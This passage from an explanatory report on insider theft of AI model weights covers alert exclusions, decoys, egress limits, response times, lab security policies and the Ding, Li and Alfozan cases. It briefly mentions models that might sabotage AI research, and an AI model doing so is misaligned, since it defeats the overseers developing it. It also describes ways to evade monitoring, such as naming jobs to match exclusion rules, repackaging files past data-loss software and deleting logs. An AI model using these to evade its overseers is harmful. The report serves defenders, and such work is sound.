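A lab could easily create the same kind of gap. Suppose it raises an alert whenever a job reads a checkpoint outside the user's own projects, and evaluation jobs cause 6,000 of its 11,000 false alarms. Excluding every job whose name begins with "eval" would save 3,000 analyst hours a year and double the precision. But users choose their own job names, so the intruder on Dana's account could have avoided this alert by calling the job "eval-test" instead of "test". The lab would be safer if it excluded only jobs that the evaluation team's own service launches, because an intruder would have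 to take over that service to avoid the alert this way. The alert statistics would not show which exclusion is safer, because both remove the same false alarms and the statistics leave out undetected thefts.

SigmaHQ serves many organisations at once, so a single company that tunes its rules for its own systems might remove exclusions more often than these numbers suggest. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran see evidence against this in interviews that Vermeer and colleagues held with 17 professionals at security service providers, where exclusions were also routine and rarely revisited. One of the two researchers checked 120 of the program's decisions by hand and couldn't decide 27 of them. He confirmed 83 per cent of the suppressions he could judge. The program also counts some rewritten exclusions as withdrawals, which makes the build-up look smaller than it is. The study covers rules for single log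 records, not baselines.

The remedies take little effort. A lab can give each exclusion an expiry date, so that someone has to renew it, and can refuse any exclusion that an ordinary user could satisfy by choosing a particular name. To clear a backlog, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would start with the exclusions that are both broad and open to anyone, which make up 657 of the 5,336 entries in their data.

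### How much evidence to wait for

An alternative to silencing a noisy detector is to look for signals that innocent people seldom produce. One such signal is contact with a decoy, or honeypot, such as a fake checkpoint or design document that nobody needs for their work. A good decoy makes F very small in the odds formula, so a single contact can be strong evidence. It isn't proof, because a curious researcher may open the file by mistake, and so may a program that indexes everything on a server. An insider who recognises a decoy will also avoid it.

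A lab that uses decoys therefore has to choose how many contacts with them it needs before it acts against someone. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) model this choice mathematically in *When Suspicion Adds Up*. They chose the contact rates for illustration and observed no real employees. Their model covers industrial systems such as power grids, where the decoys imitate meter readings and controls, but the reasoning also applies to files.

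In the model, everyone starts with no contacts, and each contact moves a person one step closer to being flagged. Contacts happen at random, at a steady average rate that is higher for malicious insiders than for innocent staff. If the rule is to flag people at their first contact, the chance of flagging someone within time T is

1 − e^(−nλT)

where n is the number of decoys and λ is how often that kind of person touches any one decoy. Suppose malicious insiders touch each decoy 0.5 times a week on average, and innocent staff 0.1 times. To catch 99 per cent of the malicious insiders, nT must be at least 9.2. With that much exposure to decoys, the same rule would flag 60 per cent of the innocent staff.

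Waiting for more evidence helps in this model because malicious insiders are assumed to return to a decoy far more often than innocent staff do. If the lab flags people after two contacts, it can catch 99 per cent of malicious insiders while flagging 28 per cent of innocent staff. If it waits for three, it flags 16 or 6 per cent of innocent staff, depending on how likely malicious insiders are to return a third time. A stricter rule doesn't always reduce false accusations, though, because the lab may need more decoys to catch as many malicious insiders, and the extra decoys also catch innocent people. In one scenario, waiting for three contacts led to more false accusations than waiting for two.

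Mehrani and colleagues then put a price on both kinds of harm:

expected cost = a × (time the thief stays undetected) + f × (number of innocent people flagged)

Here a is the damage per unit of time while the thief has access, and f is the cost of one false accusation, including the investigation and the disruption to work. The time the thief has access and the number of false accusations are both averages. In the model, one of five employees is malicious, and if the detector never flags the thief, somebody else stops the damage after ten units of time. For each threshold, Mehrani and colleagues searched for the number of decoys and the monitoring period with the lowest cost, using nine combinations of contact rates.

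| Damage per unit of time (a) | Cost of one false accusation (f) | Median cost of waiting for two contacts | Median cost of waiting for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 74 per cent less than acting on the first | 81 to 88 per cent less |
| 100 | 100 | 42 per cent less | 55 to 60 per cent less |
| 100 | 10 | 9 per cent more | 10 to 14 per cent more |

The lab should wait when false accusations would do serious harm, and usually act at once when delay would. The table shows how much this choice can matter, and that waiting is still better when the two harms are equal.

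The invented lab has 2,999 innocent users for each thief, compared with four in the model, so the same contact rates would produce about 750 times as many false accusations per thief. Such a lab would have to place its decoys where innocent people almost never go. If each innocent user had a one in 1,000 chance of touching a decoy in a year, the lab would see about three innocent first contacts a year, few enough to investigate each one.

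The model also treats flagging as a single act, whereas a lab can respond in stages. An analyst could quietly read the logs after one contact, and the lab could suspend the person's access to weights only after a second. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* is an earlier paper on the same trade-off. Because hackers are rare among users, it treats acting on every signal as too costly and ignoring them all as pointless, so it analyses policies that set a waiting time before the response.

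How long a lab can safely wait depends on what the thief wants. The decoy model assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate, which fits an insider who collects research notes for months. But someone who copies model weights does nearly all the damage by the time the last part of the file leaves the network, and may never touch a second decoy.

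## Can an alert stop model weights from leaving in time?

An alert about a copy in progress is useful only if someone, or some program, acts before the copy is complete. The time available depends on the size of the data and the speed at which it can leave:

transfer time = size / rate

The table applies this to four kinds of data, using a 1-terabyte model as an example. A connection between data centres can easily carry 1 gigabyte per second.

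| Data | At 1 GB/s | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Sample of training data, 10 GB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Code, 10 MB | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | Under two minutes |
| Design document, 100 kB | Instant | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |

With an egress limit of 100 kilobytes per second, stealing the weights would take four months, but stealing code and research notes would take only two minutes. Egress limits therefore protect weights far better than know-how. To protect code and notes, a lab has to respond when someone opens or collects them, because nobody can react within the two minutes needed to transfer them.

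### How fast the lab has to respond

This table shows how much of the 1-terabyte file has left by the time the lab cuts the connection.

| Delay before the cut-off | At 1 GB/s | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (automatic block) | 6 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 0.0006 per cent |
| 1 hour (analyst on duty) | All | 3.6 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
| 64 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | All | All | 2.3 per cent |
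| 30 days (monthly review) | All | All | 26 per cent |

At the highest speed, only an automatic block is quick enough. At 10 megabytes per second, an analyst can stop the copy if they are on duty, but not if they first see the alert on Monday. At the lowest speed, even a monthly review would catch the theft before most of the file had left. A partial copy is worth much less than a whole one because a model missing a large part of its weights doesn't work properly.

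The delay is longer than the half hour an analyst might spend on an alert. Detectors that score a whole day's activity, such as the one Cain and Beadles built, give no result until the day is over. The alert then waits in a queue, and after reading the logs, the analyst has to find and persuade someone with the authority to cut the connection. Noticing the problem may take longest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic took 90 minutes to shut down unauthorised use of its models by a few contractors, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights.

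In Dana's invented week, the intruder had sent out 40 gigabytes by 4 a.m. on Friday. If the upload began at 3 a.m., its speed was about 11 megabytes per second, and the 2-terabyte checkpoint would have taken 50 hours, until 5 a.m. on Sunday. When an analyst opened the alert at nine on Friday morning, the intruder would have had 12 per cent of the file. By nine on Monday, the intruder would have had all of it for more than a day. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, the intruder would have had only 1.4 per cent by Monday morning.

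The lab could also have acted earlier. The sign-in from abroad came two days before the upload, and the job that copied the checkpoint to a temporary folder came one day before. Responding to either would have added that time to the 50 hours. But each event was weak evidence on its own, so a lab that wants to act this early needs responses that do little harm when the alert is wrong.

### Setting the limit

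A lab can turn the calculation round and work out the egress limit from its own response time. If it may need 64 hours to notice and stop a transfer, and can accept losing 5 per cent of a 1-terabyte file, the limit is

0.05 × 1 TB / 64 hours ≈ 217 kB/s

The size in this formula should be that of the smallest copy worth stealing. A training checkpoint, for instance, also contains working data that isn't needed to run the model. If the smallest useful copy is a quarter of a terabyte, the limit falls to about 54 kilobytes per second.

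Ordinary traffic limits how low the cap can be. A service that writes a million tokens per second for its customers, at about four bytes per token, sends out 4 megabytes of text every second. A single cap that leaves room for this traffic would let a terabyte of weights leave in about 70 hours. Research machines don't serve customers and can have a much lower cap, as long as the two kinds of traffic use separate routes. The cap also has to apply to the total across machines, because 100 machines that may each send 100 kilobytes per second can together send 10 megabytes per second.

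Some approved copies of the weights have to leave quickly. Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights have to reach those companies' machines. A lab has to exempt such transfers from its cap on network traffic and then protect the exemption, because the cap won't slow any transfer that uses it. The cap also doesn't limit data carried out on a physical device.

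### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is its name for a stronger set of protections against misuse of its models and theft of their weights. The more than 100 new controls included egress limits on the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than the other controls, most of which follow established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

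The company said that its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It did not claim that the limits were that low yet. Setting them had already helped by making staff find out how data was leaving the company's systems, since an analyst who knows the normal routes can more easily recognise an unusual one.

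Anthropic's two-party control applies earlier, when someone asks for access to the weights. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief with one stolen account therefore can't reach the weights alone, and analysts have fewer accounts to watch at any one time.

Some of these measures were on an October 2024 list of controls that Anthropic planned to build, which appears in the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to remove standing access to the weights, place fake weights as decoys, and write response playbooks, which set out in advance what to do about each kind of alert. Playbooks save time because nobody has to work out during an incident who may stop a training run.

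In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with an updated list of controls. It claimed that the egress limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest claim than the aim it set in 2025. The list also contains several fixed rules that work without any detector:

- Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights.
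- Systems refuse sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.
- Technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.

These controls depend on one another. Hourly sign-in protects a large model from stolen credentials only if the egress limit is low, because in an hour a thief could copy 3.6 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second but only 360 megabytes at 100 kilobytes per second. In this list, Anthropic gave neither its egress limit nor measurements of how quickly its staff respond to alerts. Keeping the limit secret is reasonable, since a thief could use it for planning, but it means outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic.

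The report also lists automated anomaly detection but does not describe how well it works. Anthropic considered going further. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that its candidates for ambitious security research in February included models of user and service behaviour that would adapt as working habits changed. By April it had instead chosen a small prototype of a research environment with extreme security and isolated networks, and a way to prove which model had produced a given output.

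A network with no outside connection (an air gap) reduces the rate in the formula to zero, at least for theft over the network. Anthropic's view of such isolation has shifted during the year. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that its first discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, it said that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow people's work, and that it planned to run inference, in which a finished model answers requests, in isolated environments soon. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research, since a service mostly needs to let questions in and answers out, whereas researchers use many tools and outside sources. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

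Those records will help only where they are complete. ai.rud.is (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all usage on sensitive clusters. On an unmonitored machine, a lab can rely only on fixed limits.

### From a log entry to a block

A lab can respond to an alert in several ways, from mild to drastic. They differ in how much they hinder a thief and how much harm they do when the alert is wrong.

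| Response | Effect on someone using a stolen account | Effect on a malicious insider | Cost if the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | None until someone reads the log | None until someone reads the log | Storage and, later, an analyst's time |
| Ask the user | Exposes the thief if the question reaches the real owner | Gives the insider a warning and a chance to invent a reason | A few minutes |
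| Require a second person | The thief must convince a colleague | The insider must convince a colleague or recruit one | A wait, possibly a long one at night |
| Suspend the account | Shuts the thief out of everything the account can reach | Shuts the insider out, and reveals the investigation | A researcher who can't work, and perhaps failed jobs |
| Block the transfer | Stops the copy | Stops the copy | An interrupted backup, checkpoint copy or training run |

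Asking the user is often the best way to deal with a suspicious sign-in. A phone call to Dana on Wednesday morning would have settled the matter, because she knew she hadn't signed in from abroad at 3:10. A message sent through her account would have been useless, since the intruder could have answered it. If Dana were the thief, however, the call would only alert her that she was being watched. An analyst who can't tell whether she is the thief may prefer to ask her manager about the project, or to require a colleague's approval for the next read of the weights.

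Suspending an account does not necessarily stop the jobs it has already started or close its open connections. The copying job in Dana's week may have been running under a shared service account, in which case suspending only Dana's account might have left it running. The playbook for stolen accounts therefore has to include stopping the person's running jobs and closing their open connections.

A lab can also slow a transfer down, which is a middle option between asking and blocking. Suppose software detects the 11-megabyte-per-second upload after a minute and reduces it to 100 kilobytes per second until an analyst has looked at it. The remaining 2 terabytes would then need more than seven months. A harmless transfer would finish late, but it wouldn't fail, and the analyst could restore its speed with one command. This won't work for small files, which will have finished uploading before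 the software reacts.

### What a wrong block costs

The most expensive wrong block is one that stops a large training run. Thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results at every step, so if a block disconnects one machine, all the others may have to wait. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, saves a checkpoint every three hours and takes an hour to restart. A wrong block would then waste an average of an hour and a half of work plus the hour to restart, which comes to $50,000.

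Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a block would prevent and C the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

If H is $78 million, the reported computing cost of GPT-4, blocking pays off when the chance of a real theft is above about 1 in 1,600. The hypothetical detector in the previous section easily meets this threshold, because it produced only 22 false alarms for each real one. The wrong blocks would cost about $1.1 million for every real alert.

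The formula doesn't account for the lab keeping its weights after a theft, which may make its commercial loss smaller than $78 million, or for the harm to others, which could be much greater. It also ignores the disruption to researchers, who would see the wrong blocks and almost never a theft. If all 110 false alarms a year halted a run, there would be a halt about every three days. The halts would cost $5.5 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the cluster's annual bill. The lab would recover that money if the blocks prevented one $78 million theft every 14 years, but a research team probably wouldn't put up with the interruptions for long. It would probably demand exclusions or have the automatic block switched off, as Target's security staff did with their tool's automatic deletion.

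Blocking a checkpoint copy is less disruptive at first because the training run can usually continue. But it leaves the lab without a backup of its latest work, so if the storage system then fails, the lab has to go back to an older copy. If the training program waits for each copy to finish, the block also stops the run.

Restarting training may take longer than stopping it if someone has to check the work first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks in 2026 while it built a new monitoring tool. When most of the training had resumed, a few environments were still waiting for a manual review. This was not a false alarm, but a lab that halts training because of a suspected intruder would also have to decide when it is safe to continue.

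Labs can reduce mistaken blocks by blocking automatically only where there is almost no legitimate traffic. A research machine that holds weights has little reason to send gigabytes to a new destination outside the company, so blocking such transfers will rarely interrupt legitimate work. Approved routes can let backups and copies between clusters through. The software should also cut only the outgoing connection and leave the job running, so that a mistake delays a copy instead of destroying a day's training.

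### Which insiders the company standards cover

A lab's security claims apply to particular attackers, and the people with the easiest access to the weights may not be among them. In May 2025, Anthropic said that its ASL-3 security would protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders. It defined a basic insider as someone who has neither lasting nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. The distinction depends on access, not skill, so an engineer with no experience of theft is a sophisticated insider if their job lets them request access. Anthropic's claim did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

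The definitions don't make clear how to classify cloud company staff, who aren't Anthropic employees but may be able to reach the machines that run the models. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats.

The exclusion was new that month. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The danger at this level was that many people with basic scientific training could get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights didn't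 change the level of risk much. Its other main concern, about models that can do AI research, was mostly that the models themselves might carry out sabotage, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

This is a reasonable argument about one kind of danger, but a single thief could sell or publish the file, and then many people would have an unguarded model. The argument also leaves out commercial loss. A rival company that buys the weights from an employee harms the developer even if nobody builds a weapon.

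Insiders who are out of scope still face some controls, since an employee with access needs a second person's approval and the egress limit slows everyone down. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among its continuing work. In its February 2026 risk report, it still left them out of scope and said that defending against them needed security investments beyond what the company had achieved.

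Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and recommends much stricter ones for the industry once AI can fully automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. At that stage, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require monitoring and internal barriers that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't. The recommendations also focus mainly on what insiders could do with a model, and only partly on whether they could steal it.

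### What the law asks

Anthropic says it deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in documents separate from its policy. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties. "Internal" plainly includes employees with access, so a developer can't describe only its defences against outsiders. The law leaves the choice of defences to the developer.

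The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet this duty. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. The code's measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and alerts when someone copies the weights to a device that the developer doesn't manage. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

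Neither the Californian law nor the European code sets a maximum egress rate or a deadline for responding to an alert. A developer could therefore have all the required alerts and still lose a terabyte in 17 minutes.

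## What do known thefts and break-ins at AI companies show?

Three employees of AI companies have faced court over what they allegedly took or tried to take: Linwei Ding of Google, Xuechen Li of xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI. Their cases concern documents, code and conversations. An egress limit hardly slows the loss of any of these, so the companies depended on somebody noticing. Only Ding's case has reached a verdict. Most public information about the other two comes from xAI, which sued Li, and the prosecutors who charged Alfozan.

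### A year of small uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the chips in its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the figure to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

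In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors alleged that pasted notes converted to PDFs got past Google's data loss prevention software, which monitors transfers out of the network. Such software often recognises a confidential document by its label or its resemblance to a known file, and a PDF made from pasted notes may have neither. The transfer to Google Cloud may not have looked odd either, because Google runs the service and its staff use it all the time.

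Baselines would also have had difficulty detecting the copying. About 250 working days passed between the first upload and the last, so 1,000 files averages four a day. For the engineer in the earlier example, who reads 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 15, four extra files would give a daily z-score of about 0.3. The z-score for the whole period's total would be 4.2, or 2.1 with the lower count of 500 files, and real scores would be lower because busy days come in runs. If Ding copied only files that he would have opened anyway, his reading wouldn't have changed.

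Facade was unlikely to rank Ding highly, because it is designed to find people who open things outside their own work. Google had restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose jobs related to them, including Ding.

Google already compared badge scans with sign-in locations, which might have revealed that a colleague was using Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Its investigators instead discovered this at the end of December 2023, after they had begun to suspect Ding, by watching footage of the building's entrance.

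### An alert with an innocent explanation

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. The indictment doesn't specify how, but it describes logs of file transfers and regular checks by software and analysts.

An investigator spoke to Ding on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the hundreds of earlier files or the two Chinese companies he was involved with. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

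Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of one of those companies. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

The alert had been correct, and the records that proved the larger theft already existed when the investigator spoke to Ding. Asking a suspected insider is a weak check because he can give a plausible explanation, as Ding did. The delay also gave him time to download the stolen secrets to his own computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after he signed the statement. Google's monitoring couldn't be expected to see a download from his own cloud account to his own machine.

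A lab could avoid this by searching a person's past transfers whenever it confirms an upload to a personal account, whatever explanation the person gives. The search works only if the lab keeps its logs long enough. Ding's first upload was 19 months old when Google found it. If Google's logs had gone back one year, investigators would have seen only the last four months of his copying.

On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled the evidence could not prove that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government. Detailed records of what someone copied may still leave doubt about whom that person meant to help.

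On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced former Google engineer Linwei Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic and brazen" theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

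### Copying on the way out

Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned on 28 July, and he stayed at xAI until 1 August.

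xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during what it called a routine review of security software logs, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports. That was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li had left. xAI says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten note and at meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present.

He had allegedly tried to hide it by renaming and compressing the files before he uploaded them, and by deleting his browser history and system logs. Renaming can defeat a rule that looks for certain file names, and compression can defeat one that looks for certain text, but neither hides that a laptop sent data to an outside destination. A log review still exposed him, so he presumably missed some records or couldn't reach them. This is a good reason for a lab to send copies of its laptops' logs to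 a server that their users can't alter.

xAI listed its security practices in the complaint, including staff training, background checks and encrypted laptops. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the laptop, but Li was the person signed in to it. A model of who opens what would also have had little to work with, because his job gave him responsibilities across xAI's whole technology.

Li's resignation gave xAI a better opportunity to find the copying. He worked there for four more days, and a check of his recent transfers during that time could have found it. If a lab of 3,000 people loses 15 per cent of its staff a year and spends an hour checking each of the 450 leavers, the checks would take 450 hours, about a quarter of one analyst's year. Checking only the last 30 days before a resignation would have found the upload that Ding made in December 2023, but not the main theft,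 which had ended almost eight months before he resigned.

On his last day at xAI, Li signed the kind of certificate that requires departing employees to confirm they have returned all company documents. Ding had signed something similar for Google. These statements help a company in court, and xAI sued Li partly for breaching his, but they can't reveal a theft.

Because xAI found the copy after Li had left, it also needed his cooperation to get it back. On 18 August, he handed over devices and gave permission to search them. xAI says he had changed the password to an important account on the day it discovered the copying, and that he hadn't disclosed some of his other accounts. On 2 September, his lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order but raised concerns about self-incrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal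 Probe* (2025).

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. In her view, asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal. Her ruling doesn't settle whether Li copied the files. xAI's logs could show files leaving the company, but not what anyone did with them afterwards.

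OpenAI has made a similar claim about one of its former employees, who it says sent more than 100 files to personal accounts on his last day, 2 June 2026. Apple disputes OpenAI's claims. If OpenAI is right, a check during the notice period would have come too early to catch this. A lab would have to repeat the check after the account closed, or block uploads to personal accounts from the day someone resigns.

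### A recorder behind a television

Alfozan, who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, is charged with trying to intercept conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági ügy az OpenAI-nál* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Washington Post, attributes the discovery to a security check. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

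Logs would not have recorded the conversations themselves, but they allegedly recorded the preparations. Besides the searches about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, the criminal complaint cites questions to a workplace tool about building addresses, the sizes and calendars of meeting rooms, and where leaders and outside partners met. In *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat dates these questions from 17 August to 16 September. One was a request for a list of that day's meetings in a particular room.

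It's unclear whether the questions, which began six weeks before anyone found the recorder, were a missed warning. Investigators picked out the ones in the complaint after they had a suspect, and it's impossible to judge how unusual they were without knowing how many colleagues asked similar ones. If one in 100 employees at a lab of 3,000 asked each month where executives meet, the lab would have 30 people a month to look into, nearly all of them arranging meetings. Looking only for people who asked the whole set of questions and had no part in the meetings would have shortened that list.

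Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's spouse allegedly received much more incriminating questions, which asked for help with building, hiding and remotely operating a continuous audio recorder. OpenAI would not normally have counted that account as his, and a baseline for his work account would not have included these requests.

The room had no security camera when the recorder was hidden there, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, or eight by Kikar HaShabbat's account, but that is weak evidence about someone who works in the building. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports an allegation that he was not authorised to use the room. If so,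 a badge reader on its door would have kept him out or recorded his entry.

After the discovery, a camera in the room proved more useful than the earlier records. On 5 October, it showed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television. People in a meeting room rarely have a reason to look there, so anyone who did would stand out. On the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

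OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. The company was promoting its own product, and it didn't answer a request for more information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The camera and the bag would have pointed to the same person, so it's hard to tell how much the models helped.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. His lawyer has denied suggestions of a foreign plot and asked people to presume him innocent. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

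### Outsiders in employees' accounts

In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron used employees' accounts to reach OpenAI's shared code repository in less than 72 hours. Google took up to six days to notice Ding's December upload and question him about it, and xAI took 17 days to discover Li's alleged copying. At either speed, Hacktron's researchers would have finished before anyone looked at the evidence. In October 2026, outside researchers also got into Anthropic's Slack, where messages and files are useful to a thief as soon as they are opened.

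These break-ins are better evidence of how intruders get in than of whether they would be detected. Researchers demonstrating a flaw can stop once they have proved they can get in, and Hacktron's team stopped before the searching, collecting and uploading that a behavioural detector would mostly rely on. A thief with the same access would have produced more detectable activity, but perhaps only for the few minutes needed to copy the code.

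### How long discovery took

The table gives the time from each act until the company discovered it. The figures for Li and Alfozan depend on allegations.

| Act | Delay before discovery | What led to the discovery | Part played by behaviour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads, May 2022 to May 2023 | 19 months after the first, 8 months after the last | News of his pitch to investors | Reconstructed the theft afterwards from network records |
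| Ding's upload on 2 December 2023 | Up to 6 days | Google's monitoring, by a method not made public | Caught the upload, but after the files had left |
| Li's copying on 25 July 2025 | 17 days | Review of security logs | Found the copying afterwards |
| Alfozan's recorder, about 28 September 2026 | 2 days | Security check of the room | No known part in the discovery; records of searches helped to reconstruct the preparations |
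| OpenAI's claim about files sent on 2 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | No known part |
| Researchers' access to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Not established | Not established | No known part |

Monitoring detected two of the four acts with a known delay before discovery, but it didn't prevent the copying in either case. It isn't clear that a baseline of normal behaviour led to either detection. An upload to a personal account breaks a fixed rule, which can be checked without a baseline, and xAI's "routine review" could have been a person reading a list of transfers.

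The physical search had the shortest delay, but this comparison makes searches look more effective than they are. The recorder stayed in the room, where anyone who looked behind the television could find it, while copying a file leaves only a log entry. The delay is also counted from the day the recorder was installed, and it was 44 days if counted from the first of Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms.

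Records were more useful once a company had a suspect. Google searched one employee's history only after a tip about him, and the search uncovered a year of copying that its software had let through. Tracing where one person's files went is easier than using software to pick that person out of thousands. This is a reason to keep detailed logs even if the software that scores them is poor.

### The cases nobody hears about

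Court cases are a biased sample of thefts. A company can't sue over a theft it never discovered, so the true delays must be longer on average than those in the table. Careless people are probably also more likely to be caught. Ding pitched his company in public, Li allegedly copied files just before resigning, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his identification. An insider who stays in the job and never boasts about the files would be much harder to find.

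The opposite bias arises because companies have little reason to publicise a theft they have stopped. Google, for instance, has said little about the malicious events that Facade exposed. Google also handled Ding's case privately at first, with an interview and a signed promise. If he had never appeared at that investor conference, outsiders might not have learned of the December upload or the earlier theft.

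These two omissions make it impossible to work out a success rate from the public record. Suppose insiders at AI labs attempt 20 thefts. Monitoring might stop 14 of them, while companies discover three too late and miss three. Or it might stop none, while companies discover the same three too late and miss the other 17. Court records and news reports would include three late discoveries in both cases.

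Some private records would help to tell these possibilities apart. A lab knows how many attempts it has blocked and how many warnings it has settled with an interview, and it could publish those numbers without naming anyone. It can't count the thefts it missed, but a staged exercise like Google's would help it estimate what share of thefts it misses.

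## What changes when AI agents do the work and AI models read the alerts?

Ding pasted Google's text into his notes himself, so his account records showed what he had done. Account records show an employee's own actions less reliably when the employee hands work to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a search engine. The agent often works under the employee's account, so a detector that scores the account is scoring a mixture of the employee's activity and the agent's.

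In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

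### Why baselines built on people stop working

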